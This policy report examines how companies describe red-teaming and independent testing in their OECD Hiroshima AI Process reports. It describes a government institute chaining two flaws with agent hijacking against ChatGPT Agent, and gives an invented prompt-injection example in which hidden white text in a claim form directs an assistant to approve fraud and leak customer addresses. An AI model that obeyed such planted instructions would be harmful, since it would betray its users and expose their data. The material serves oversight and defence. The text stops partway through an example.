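An outside lab needs access to unreleased models, and a developer can reasonably insist on checking that the lab's publication doesn't reveal trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But a right to approve the text for "factual accuracy" as well gives the developer influence over how outsiders describe its product. A reader who sees the word "independent" under 1c would want to know about that right, although it doesn't mean that the assessors were wrong or that OpenAI suppressed their findings.

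The OECD tells organisations not to put confidential or proprietary information in their reports. That rule would justify OpenAI leaving out a particular contract or an unpublished result, but hardly the existence of a review process, which the company described to the Future of Life Institute and on its own website within the same year.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the test, which is the company's most detailed public example of outside red-teaming. The April report could not have included it because the test took place three months later.

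Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team then attacked the released version. It found two new security vulnerabilities. At first it thought that other protections made them impossible to exploit. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computers that the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

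From May 2025 the British institute (now the AI Security Institute) also attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute's team unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal policy documents, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two sides met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing software, changing enforcement and further training its filters. OpenAI says its other stress-testing of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

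The institutes had more access than a real attacker would, so the flaws they found don't show how often criminals would succeed. OpenAI wrote the account itself, and the agreements behind the tests were voluntary. The account still covers nearly every point on the checklist: who tested, roughly when, with what access, for which risks, how often the best attack worked and what OpenAI did about it.

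OpenAI's April report mentioned the same two institutes only briefly, naming them under 1c and noting under 1h that it had signed voluntary agreements with them in August 2024. Some brevity was unavoidable, since OpenAI had not yet asked them to test an agent's security in this way. But the later account also weakens a common argument for leaving results out, that they would help attackers, because OpenAI published the success rate of a serious attack on a popular product after fixing the vulnerability.

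## Japanese companies, business software suppliers and small organisations in 2025

Twenty of the 25 first-round reports came from organisations other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nine of these twenty are Japanese companies. Six are smaller model makers and suppliers of business software and services: Salesforce, AI21, TELUS, Milestone, KYP.ai and Infosys. The other five are TELUS Digital, three very small firms and a Korean preparatory school. Many of the twenty build on models that someone else trained, so it is less clear what they should have tested.

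### Which Japanese companies red-team

The growing number of Japanese reports won praise at an OECD meeting in Paris, according to the University of Tokyo (2026). Of the nine companies, NTT (2025), KDDI (2025) and SoftBank (2025) run telephone networks. NEC (2025) and Fujitsu (2025) sell computer systems, Hitachi (2025) is an industrial conglomerate, and Rakuten (2025) is best known for online shopping. Preferred Networks (2025) and ABEJA (2025) specialise in AI.

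| Company | Language models of its own | Red-teaming in its answers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Yes | Yes, manual and automated | None mentioned; outsiders advise |
| NTT | Yes | Yes, for models the public uses | Yes, unnamed |
| NEC | Yes | Yes, mostly as security tests | Yes, for generative AI, unnamed |
| Fujitsu | Not clear from its answers on testing | Yes, simulated attacks | None mentioned; outsiders advise |
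| Preferred Networks | Yes | "Considering" it, but also "as necessary" | Planned |
| Rakuten | Yes | Not by that name | None mentioned |
| ABEJA | Yes | No | None mentioned; outsiders advise |
| KDDI | Yes, through a subsidiary | No | None mentioned; outsiders advise |
| Hitachi | No | No | Customers, and a "third-party" quality check |

### SoftBank's fixed questions

SoftBank gives the most specific account of red-teaming among the nine, though it is spread across several answers. Under 1c, the main question on testing, SoftBank writes that it doesn't release services that fall short of its quality standards, and that it "incorporates the evaluation results of the AI red-teaming into post-learning processes". "Post-learning" is probably a translation of the term for post-training, the stage at which developers adjust how a trained model behaves.

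SoftBank describes its method under 2a and 2b. People attack the model by hand, and automated benchmarks score it for harmful content, bias and privacy violations. Staff prepare a fixed set of hostile questions for each category of risk and study the model's answers. Where the model does badly, they write new training data and red-team it further. This explains how a test leads to a change, as the OECD had asked, but SoftBank doesn't give an example.

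SoftBank also cites two research papers as the basis for its safety evaluations. One collects questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the other tests whether a model refuses harmless questions. The second test is important because a model could get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything.

A fixed list of questions is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, though. A tester who almost succeeds with one question can't follow it up if the next is already written. The manual tests may allow follow-up questions, but SoftBank doesn't say how many people run them or for how long, and says under 2h that "specific details are not disclosed".

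SoftBank's answer to 3a.iii is unusually clear. The company copied out the items on the OECD's list that its public documents contain and left out red-teaming results, so a reader can conclude that it doesn't publish them. Anthropic's answer to the same question, that "all of the information" was public, was less informative.

Under 1f, on outside expertise, SoftBank describes an ethics committee with external members, lawyers it consults when necessary, and organisations that helped it write a checklist. None of them seems to test a model. Under 6a, SoftBank mentions a group of hackers called the "Red Team", but they attack the company's internal computer systems.

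### Who counts as a third party

In its answer to 1c, NTT says that for language models that the general public uses, "we seek third-party red team testing to assess AI vulnerabilities". For systems used inside one organisation, NTT's own staff instead check that the system works. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the organisation's documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes the answer.

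It makes sense to test public chatbots harder, since they attract more hostile users. But an internal system may hold more sensitive documents, and an attacker can reach it by planting instructions in a file it will read. NTT's wording is also ambiguous, because a company can "seek" outside testing without always getting it.

NTT doesn't name its testers under 1f either. In that answer, it says it revises its definitions of risk using "insights from international discussions, industry groups, and academic exchanges" and will consider later whether it needs continuing outside checks after a launch. Someone who read only this answer would probably conclude that no outsider tests NTT's models.

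NEC's answer to 1c has three headings, two of which resemble boxes in the OECD's pilot draft. Under "red teaming", NEC says that developers must or should, depending on the security level, check their own work with vulnerability scans or penetration tests (simulated break-ins) from internal security teams. Under "independent external testing", it says that testers can be "in-house" or from other NEC group companies, as long as they are separate from the project.

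On the scale Longpre and Appel propose, in-house testing is first-party, however separate the team. NEC still deserves credit for explaining what it means by independent external testing, because most readers would otherwise have assumed that outsiders did the testing. It adds under 1f that outsiders do assess the security of its generative AI, and under 2b that the model developers and business divisions discuss countermeasures to the risks found in external evaluations.

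NEC uses CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities, to score flaws before shipment. The scale works for a security flaw in a server, but it is hard to see how it would rate a chatbot that gives worse advice to women than to men. NEC uses a separate dataset to check AI for bias before shipping it.

Hitachi uses "third party" in yet another way. Under 1c, it says that it has no language models of its own and will "therefore" not conduct third-party assessments of them. When it builds a system that uses AI, a "third-party organization (independent from the development process)" verifies its quality, and the customer runs acceptance tests. The wording in brackets suggests that this organisation could be another department of Hitachi. Under 1f, Hitachi mentions only outside advisers to its AI Supervisory Committee.

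NTT, NEC and Hitachi would all count as companies that report third-party testing, although the testers may be an outside red team for NTT, a sister company for NEC and a quality department at Hitachi.

### Fujitsu's 7,700 vulnerabilities

In its answer to 1c, Fujitsu describes two programs it developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The first is a scanner that automatically attacks a language model and covers more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities. The second is a guardrail, which blocks attacks and harmful answers.

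This is the only figure about attacks in the nine companies' answers on testing, and it describes the scanner's coverage, not how many attacks succeeded. Fujitsu doesn't identify any model or product that it scanned. Its answer links to a press release about the technology and reads more like a product description than an account of the company's own testing. Automated scans also mostly repeat known kinds of attack, and a larger library doesn't remove that limit.

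Under 1f, Fujitsu says it draws on "external experts, such as AISI", probably Japan's AI Safety Institute. Fujitsu doesn't say what the institute did. The institute may have tested a model, or Fujitsu's staff may have read its publications.

### Interviews, literature and ethics reviews

KDDI doesn't mention red-teaming in its answer to question 1c. Its internal auditors interview staff about a risk checklist completed in the planning phase, and an advisory board of outside experts meets when needed. There is no finished system to attack in the planning phase, so these interviews can't show how it will behave. KDDI says under 2c that it runs tests in an isolated environment before launch, and it suggests test methods for each item on the checklist, but it doesn't describe them. Its language models come from its subsidiary ELYZA, and the report explains how ELYZA removes harmful material from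 training data but not how it tests the models.

ABEJA's answer to 1c is boilerplate: "We identify appropriate, industry-accepted testing methodologies by researching relevant literature." The company requires tests before release and evaluates the results before deciding whether to go ahead, but it doesn't name any methods. It is more forthcoming under 1e, where it warns that its metrics, particularly the quantitative ones, don't measure the exact size of a risk. Few of the nine gave the OECD such caveats, although it had asked for them.

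Ethics reviews can show a company that it shouldn't build a system at all, which red-teaming wouldn't, but they can't show whether certain prompts would make a finished system reveal confidential information. Fujitsu says on its website that staff from its technology, business, human rights and legal departments must check the ethics of every AI project, and that it rejects projects that can't reduce the risks these staff identify. Under 2h of its OECD report, Fujitsu mentions an ethical review but not that the review can stop a project. Including this would have helped to answer the sixth question on the checklist, about decisions.

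At least six of the nine companies cite Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the communications and economy ministries have since updated (MIC and METI, 2026). The guidelines cover all of AI governance, so a reader learns little about a company's tests from the citation. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* is much closer to the OECD's question. It divides red-teaming into three processes and comes with sample documents, including risk scenarios, attack scenarios, attack results and a final report. None of the nine companies cites this guide in its answers on testing. A company that had followed it would have had most of the facts on the six-point checklist in its files.

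### Six Japanese reports on the checklist

The table covers what six of the companies wrote in their OECD reports, without the pages they link to.

| Company | Who tests? | How independent are they? | When? | For which risks? | With what results? | What did the company decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | A safety team analyses the data | No outside testers mentioned | Before release | Harmful content, bias, privacy | None | Retraining, in general terms |
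| NTT | An unnamed third party, or its own staff | Only the word "third-party" | Before deployment | "AI vulnerabilities", false answers | None; some go to customers | Warnings to users, in general terms |
| NEC | Developers, security teams, sister companies, unnamed outsiders | Partly: "external" can mean in-house | Before shipment, and after as needed | Mainly security; also bias | None | Discussion of countermeasures |
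| Preferred Networks | An outside organisation, in future | No answer | Before release, "as necessary" | Bias and security, as a plan | None unless a contract requires it | No particular case |
| Hitachi | Quality checkers and customers | Partly: separate from development | Before release | Quality, accuracy, bias | None | No particular case |
| Rakuten | Its safety and quality departments | No outside testers mentioned | Before release | Security, personal data, harmful content | None | Countermeasures, in general terms |

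None of the six mentions weapons or self-replication in its answers on testing, and the OECD had not asked about either. Several companies share information with customers instead of the public. NTT gives customers the test results for RAG systems, and NEC explains its systems to each customer individually. This helps customers who rely on the product, but not buyers who are still comparing suppliers.

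### Three kinds of empty answer

An answer to 1c might not describe any red-teaming because the organisation has nothing to red-team, because it could red-team something but doesn't, or because it does red-team but hasn't described it. Only the second case is a gap in the testing itself.

Preferred Networks, which makes the PLaMo large language models (LLMs), answered 1c with "We are considering implementing red team testing for our LLM products" and 1f with "Red teaming testing will be conducted by an external organization." These answers are more candid than most of the longer ones. They suggest that the company had not started red-teaming, but under 2e and 2h it says that red-teaming takes place "as necessary". It may have already tested some products and not others, or had a rule that it had not yet needed to apply, or the translation may be at fault. The OECD's list has no second report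 from the company, so readers can't check there whether it carried out the plan.

Companies do admit that they lack a practice when the question makes it easy. Under question 1e, seven of the nine Japanese companies said that they had no rewards for people who report flaws. Question 1c asks companies to "describe how" they test, which assumes that they do and makes it awkward to answer that they don't.

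Rakuten probably did some red-teaming that its report doesn't describe. Under 1c, it writes only that a department "conducts general security and safety-related tests" and that quality control staff add further checks. Elsewhere in the report, it says it considers particular attacks, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions in a prompt. Rakuten's website also has a 25-minute talk, *Controlling Rogue AI*, with a chapter called "AI Red Teaming". The talk is undated, so it doesn't prove that the company was red-teaming its AI in April 2025, but it suggests that Rakuten could have said more.

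Rakuten also wrote "N/A" in answer to six questions, including 5a, on how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system. That question seems to apply to Rakuten, since two of its managers told a government panel in October 2025 that it offers AI chatbots to current and prospective customers of its mobile network (Saito and Hirate, 2025, in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*). Rakuten may have meant "N/A" as "nothing to add". It answered "No" to the next question, on labelling AI content, which is less flattering but more useful to readers than "N/A".

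The small organisations have the best claim that 1c doesn't apply. The smallest size class in Bogen and colleagues' table, usually fewer than ten employees, includes the Romanian firm MGOIT, the American research and education service West Lake, and Data Privacy and AI. An adviser that runs no AI system has nothing to red-team. A school such as Fayston Preparatory School in Korea would normally have no model to move "beyond the development stage", in the words of the question. But if a school gives its pupils a chatbot for homework, somebody should first try to get harmful advice out of it. The school could at least report what it asked the supplier about testing.

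TELUS Digital, which answered "not applicable" in several sections, is harder to classify. In its first answer, it describes an inventory of all its tools involving AI and a governance team that assesses their risks using the categories of the EU's AI Act. A company that uses AI would describe itself this way. Yet four months after filing the report, TELUS Digital (2025) launched Fuel iX Fortify, a product that automatically red-teams other companies' AI systems. The same firm can use AI tools, build on them and sell tests for them, so "not applicable" means little unless the firm says which of these activities it is referring to.

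One more sentence would usually have been enough to show whether red-teaming didn't apply to an organisation, hadn't been done, or had been done with the findings kept private. For example, an organisation could have written "We train no models and run no chatbot", "We sell an assistant built on another company's model and have not yet red-teamed it", or "Our security staff attack our assistant before each release, but we keep the findings private".

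### Testing a product built on someone else's model

When several companies contribute to one product, it can easily become unclear who is responsible for testing it. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethics officer, describes a chain that runs from model developers through cloud providers and data brokers to the companies that deploy AI and their users. She writes that each new layer can bring "accountability gaps". A software supplier may assume that the model's developer has done the safety testing, but the developer can't foresee every product that others will build.

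The reports show what some companies in this position check. Rakuten adopts outside models only if they meet its security requirements, then tests the whole system before release and adds filters for personal data and harmful content. NTT checks whether a RAG system finds the right passages and whether its answers keep to them. Hitachi relies on quality checks and on the customer's acceptance. TELUS, the Canadian telecoms company, opens its report with data governance, "responsible AI practices" and trust-building. Apart from Rakuten's security tests, most of this is meant to ensure that the system works as intended or that the organisation is well run, whereas a red team would test what happens when a user wants the system to fail.

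For example, an insurer might buy an assistant that reads claim forms. A fraudster submits a form with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to approve the claim and list other customers' addresses. The model's developer never saw the insurer's forms, its database or the assistant's access rights, so the developer's system card can't show whether the trick will work. Only the supplier or the insurer can test that. The supplier would gain little from repeating a two-day trial on planning a biological weapon, which needs rare specialists and a version of the model without safeguards that a customer usually can't get.

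It therefore makes sense to base the tests on what the company changed:

- If it passes on a model unchanged, it should compare the candidates before choosing one and test the failures that matter most to its customers, in their language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Japanese.
- If it adds instructions or documents, it should test for leaks, hidden commands and false answers about the material.
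- If it connects the model to tools, such as email or payments, it should find out what an attacker could make the system do with them.
- If it trains the model further, it should repeat the tests of the original safeguards, because additional training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data look harmless.

In the last case, the company is close to being a developer itself, especially if it starts from a model with downloadable weights, because it can then remove safeguards that the original developer relied on.

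A company can test language models it didn't train, so Hitachi is wrong to argue that it has no language model and "therefore" arranges no outside assessment of one. TELUS Digital (2026) tested 34 models from 10 providers in more than 620,000 simulated attacks. Models that reason before answering were vulnerable to 19.9% of the attacks, compared with 55.1% for the others, and smaller models were consistently the easiest to exploit. TELUS Digital sells the software behind such tests and so benefits from worrying results, but the exercise still shows that choosing a model is a safety decision. Suppliers have particular reason to compare models because they often prefer small ones, which are cheap to run.

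### Should "independent" mean the same for both?

The G7's phrase "independent external testing" could reasonably require different tests from a company that adapts a model than from one that trains it. The code calls for measures "commensurate to the risks", and a firm with eight employees can't hire the range of specialists that OpenAI can. But "independent" should mean the same thing in both cases, so NEC's sister companies don't count as outsiders even when the system is small. Readers need the same facts about the testers whether the system is a new model or a claims assistant.

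Business software suppliers may find independent testers more easily than model developers do. Hitachi's customers, for example, want to find faults before they accept a system. An ordinary acceptance test mostly checks that the product does what the contract promised, rather than attacking it. But if a customer hired its own security firm to attack the system before paying for it, the testers would have no obligations to the supplier, whereas OpenAI's outside assessors need the company's approval to publish. The customer's findings would probably stay private, so the supplier would still have to disclose them to the public.

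A supplier shouldn't count the original developer's outside tests as its own. The specialists who tested GPT-4o had no access to the documents, tools and instructions that others added later. Their findings are relevant background if the reader can find them. In their answers on testing, NTT, Rakuten and Hitachi don't name the outside models they build on, so a customer can't look up the system cards. Naming the model and its version would take a few words, though a supplier that changes models often would have to keep updating its answer.

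## How the OECD and outside researchers judged the first reports

The OECD and two groups of outside researchers studied the first-round reports, and all three welcomed them. The OECD saw increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, but Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Ema and colleagues mainly asked companies why they had taken part. The studies also contributed to a dispute about whether the OECD should ask companies for more, and whether anyone should check or score their answers.

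### Three studies and their evidence

| Study | Date | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ema and colleagues | July 2025 | Interviews with people at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, and a meeting in Tokyo | No small organisations, and none that had chosen not to report |
| OECD | September 2025 | 20 reports | The organisations' own descriptions, which the OECD doesn't verify |
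| Bogen and colleagues | January 2026 | 24 reports, 110 survey responses and some interviews | A survey sample that doesn't represent the industry |

Ema and colleagues interviewed seven Japanese and four American companies online in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, and most had written their company's answers. The eight organisations that gave no interview included all five with fewer than 250 employees. Anthropic was also among the eight, but it appears in a later list of interviewed companies in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, which Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) presented at a meeting in Vancouver that July.

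Bogen and colleagues also sought views from outside the reporting companies in a survey, recruiting respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group, and about half of all respondents knew of the questionnaire but not in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence about awareness of the questionnaire than about the quality of companies' testing. The study's criticisms of the answers are based mainly on a reading of the reports.

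None of the three teams was entirely independent of the companies. The OECD was evaluating a questionnaire it had designed, and its press release quotes a Microsoft manager praising it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud division by the time it came out. Brookings disclosed both facts. The favourable passages should be read with some care because of these ties, but Bogen and colleagues still criticised the large developers.

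### What the OECD and Brookings made of the same answers

Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito wrote the OECD's analysis. According to the OECD's summary of its ten main findings, many organisations report that they red-team and use AI tools in their evaluations. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations also test in secure environments and release systems gradually. Companies that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, while those with consumer products publish system cards and similar documents.

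None of the ten findings mentions outside testers, which is surprising given the code's wording on independent external testing. The closest is that organisations often work together on research, standards and safety.

In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further than the summary and wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports alone can't support that claim, because they show only that companies describe such steps.

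Bogen and colleagues read nearly the same set of reports, plus four later ones, and were more critical. They found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would help a reader judge whether the work was effective. Most organisations also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a company actually red-teams its models.

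About a third of the reports relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers instead of answering each question separately. Some organisations used links to add detail, while others used them in place of an answer. Bogen and colleagues noticed that large firms with many published documents linked more, while smaller ones tended to answer in the text. The companies under the heaviest public scrutiny, which also have the most staff to write full answers, could therefore give less detail in their reports.

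The reports differed in scope and perspective. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or other approach. If one company describes its general red-teaming policy and another describes a campaign against one model, a reader can't tell which tests more thoroughly.

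The favourable and critical readings often rest on the same answers. OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outsiders had attacked GPT-4o supports both the OECD's point that companies red-team and Bogen and colleagues' point that they leave out the results. Google's alert threshold for dangerous capabilities supports the OECD's finding about thresholds, although Google gave no figure for it. The OECD was collecting practices, and an answer can show that a practice exists, at least on paper. Bogen and colleagues also wanted to know how well the practices work, which these answers can't show.

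The form is partly at fault. Bogen and colleagues point out that many of its questions cover whether an organisation does something, but not what it does. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, also attributes some of the wide variance between reports to the lack of structure. Companies could have volunteered more, but most people filling in a form answer only the questions on it.

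### Are larger firms better at testing?

The OECD found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, particularly for society-wide risks. This is plausible, since weapons specialists and months of testing cost money, but the sample is a poor basis for comparing organisations by size. Fifteen of the OECD's 20 organisations had at least 250 employees, according to the size classes in the appendix to the study by Bogen and colleagues, which puts Preferred Networks in the same class as Google. The other five were a school, a German software firm, a consultancy, a research and education service and the Romanian firm MGOIT. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing companies that build large AI models with organisations that don't.

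Bogen and colleagues also found that many smaller developers gave detailed answers about risk assessment and testing but little detail about governance, which fits poorly with the OECD's claim. Some wrote their reports almost like an audit file, with references to several standards, while others mixed real information with advertising. Detail doesn't prove that the testing was good, and a large company with an excellent red team may describe it in one sentence, so neither study provides much evidence about who tests best.

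### Why companies took part, and why they opposed scores

Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for five kinds of reader: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own employees. This partly explains why the answers about testing were uneven. A general statement can be enough to show the G7 that a company supports international norms, but a supplier that hopes to reassure a client's engineers has reason to describe its test procedures. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its intended readers at the start of its report.

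Many interviewees also valued writing the report because it made departments talk to one another and settle who was responsible for what. Some companies mostly rearranged material they had already published, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed, and their deadline came just after the end of the Japanese financial year in March.

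At a meeting in Tokyo on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed the interviewees, officials and academics a set of criteria with a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly, fearing that simple scores would ignore differences between businesses and discourage companies from reporting. The researchers came to share much of this concern and cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. For example, if a score rewarded the number of outside testers, a company that invited 200 people for an hour each could score higher than one that hired five specialists for a month.

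The OECD reported the same objection and added that a ranking could penalise honesty. If one company disclosed that its red team succeeded 40 times and another disclosed nothing, a ranking by failures would make the silent company look safer. This problem comes from counting failures. A scheme that gave credit for publishing the figure, whatever it was, would reward the more open company.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how companies' red-teaming can be scored, and the weaknesses of such scoring. It scores internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and the range of risks the red team covers as separate items. The chipmaker Nvidia passed on internal red-teaming because it has its own AI red team, and on external red-teaming because it had taken part in a public challenge. It failed on the range of risks because its descriptions did not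 sufficiently cover areas such as weapons and cyberattacks.

The third item is useful because it separates companies that red-team only for insults from those that also red-team for pathogens. The second is much too coarse, since a company gets the same credit for taking part in one public event as for months of work by independent specialists. The scorers also gave Nvidia full marks by default for a commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, which hardly applied because its main models produced neither. That avoids punishing a company for its business model, which was the worry in Tokyo, but it also raises the company's total score for something it hasn't done.

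The companies' objection is therefore a strong argument against a single overall score but a weaker one against a plain comparison of facts. Readers can compare what two firms disclosed about outside testers without adding up points. Bogen and colleagues favour a similar approach, with filters that let readers compare organisations of the same type or size. They also recognise that some companies might resist even this, because it would expose gaps in their practices.

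### The case for stricter questions and outside checks

A company with excellent testing currently has no good way to distinguish itself in a report from a company with hardly any. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the wider problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Stricter questions would help by making the claims specific, and outside checks would help establish whether they are accurate.

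Specific questions and audits depend on each other. An auditor can't do much with a claim that testing was "robust", but can compare a claim of 300 hours of testing with contracts and logs, so the specific questions need to come first.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that 71 of the 100 largest had publicly reported some measure to reduce those risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. The study argues that reporting frameworks should require this link. For red-teaming, a company would have to state which danger the testers found and which safeguard it then added.

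Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when they checked it, and what they found. They don't propose that the OECD audit every report. Ema and colleagues would keep audits separate from the questionnaire. The two proposals are compatible, because an organisation could commission an audit elsewhere and mention it in its OECD report.

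In their Vancouver slides, Ema and colleagues also suggested how to divide the work of keeping reports accurate. Government AI safety institutes could advise companies before and after they report, authorities and courts could act against deceptive claims, and journalists, academics and civil society could look for false claims. The OECD would then not have to do this work, for which it has no mandate from the companies.

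Even the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, writes that third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts".

Outside testing has weaknesses of its own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the people who ran them and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that outsiders often have limited model access, information and time. Asking only whether outsiders had tested a model would not reveal any of this.

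### Do published tests change what companies do?

Stricter questions would be less valuable if companies ignored test results. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 separate findings about leading AI models.

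The four researchers then narrowed these down to 211 findings that they classified as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible danger by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

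Governments didn't do much better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A company might have fixed a flaw without announcing it, announced the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the flaw, or disagreed that the risk was serious. The sample may also miss some of the most effective outside testing, because there is little for anyone to publish when a developer learns of a flaw privately and fixes it before release. OpenAI's account of the two vulnerabilities that the American institute found in ChatGPT Agent shows that a tester's finding can lead to a fix within a day.

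The study does show that when a test result is published, the public usually can't learn what happened next, which supports asking companies about their decisions as well as their results. Question 2b already asks how tests inform action. A stricter version could ask each company to list the most serious findings of the past year, including those by outsiders, and its response to each. Readers could then begin to tell whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or had not fixed it. Besides disclosure, Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

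### Would companies stop reporting?

The questionnaire is voluntary, and Bogen and colleagues warn that demanding too much detail may discourage companies from participating. Nobody has measured how many would leave, or over which questions. The strongest evidence that companies might leave is the protest in Tokyo, where they objected to a ranking. The interviews also included requests for clearer, if not harder, demands. Some interviewees suggested a word or page limit, and one participant thought some consistency might be necessary for the framework's credibility.

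The companies most likely to stop reporting because of a better question about red-teaming are probably those with little red-teaming to describe. Without their reports, readers would lose some poor answers about testing, but also whatever those companies wrote about privacy, security and governance. The companies would lose a yearly occasion to review their own practices, which many interviewees had found useful.

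The OECD could avoid most of the exodus by asking for results while accepting "we do not disclose this" as a complete answer. A company would then have no reason to leave over that question, and readers would learn more from a refusal than from a paragraph of generalities. Governments could also give companies a reason to stay. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments give weight to meaningful reports when they buy AI systems or choose partners. With these two measures, the fear of an exodus would be a weak argument against better questions, though still a good one against compulsory audits and published rankings.

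### Would results help attackers?

Some red-teaming results would help attackers if published, such as a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards or a description of a weak point in a filter. But a red-teaming exercise also produces figures and decisions that an attacker could hardly use.

| Attack details to withhold | Summary information to publish |
|---|---|
| The prompts, files or code that worked | The number of attempts and how many succeeded |
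| The order in which testers combined several weaknesses | The broad type of harm, such as leaks of personal data |
| The exact place where a filter fails | Whether the company repaired the fault and tested again |
| The correct steps in a model's advice on a weapon | Whether specialists thought the help was significant, and which safeguards followed |

If a company reports that 12 of 500 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, an attacker learns that the attack is possible but difficult, which they probably assumed already. The figure is more useful to customers, especially if the company adds that it has since fixed the fault.

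Publishing a high success rate against an unrepaired fault could attract attackers, so the company should usually wait until it has a fix. Naming a precise category can also reveal too much, since anyone who reads that "the filter fails for requests in Welsh" knows how to get past it. With biological and nuclear weapons, even an overall judgement that a model is helpful might help the wrong people choose which model to use. In these cases, a company could give the results to a government institute and say in its report that it has done so.

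Microsoft's policy makes a similar distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's promise to share relevant evaluations publicly while taking care to "minimize information hazards". That is a sensible rule for choosing what to leave out of an answer, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything. The security argument is weakest for the facts that reports omit most casually, such as how long the testers worked and who paid them.

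### Can small firms cope?

Bogen and colleagues heard that small and medium-sized firms may lack the staff and policy knowledge to handle the questionnaire. Firms that build on another company's model may also know little about how its developer trained and tested it. These concerns are fair, but the studies contain little direct evidence from the small firms that did report, because none of them gave Ema and colleagues an interview.

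Three organisations with fewer than ten employees completed the questionnaire, and the report from one of them, MGOIT, is more than twice as long as Anthropic's. A better question about red-teaming need not add much work. A firm that spent two days attacking its chatbot could write down the few facts about those tests faster than a page about its commitment to safety, and a firm that did no testing could say so in one sentence.

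A rule that required every company to pay for both outside testers and an audit would favour large companies. The OECD could instead vary its questions by an organisation's role and size. Microsoft staff, writing in the handbook by Ema and colleagues, suggested separate modules for those who develop models, those who build applications and those who deploy them. Bogen and colleagues propose a lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, without making the main form less demanding. The shortage of staff is therefore a good reason to ask small firms fewer questions, but it does not justify asking OpenAI or Google vague questions.

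### A vague answer to 1c, rewritten

Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD publish short examples of good answers. Ema and colleagues' handbook already includes a worksheet of sample answers adapted from the reports of April 2025. They tell companies to fit the samples to their own situation, to summarise linked documents in the text, and to mark each practice as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. This advice is good, but samples generalised from the first reports are likely to be vague in the same way, and a busy company may copy them.

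The following illustration is invented, but the first answer resembles many real ones:

> We conduct extensive red-teaming with internal teams and independent external experts throughout the model lifecycle. Findings inform our safety measures before deployment.

The same imaginary developer could have written this instead:

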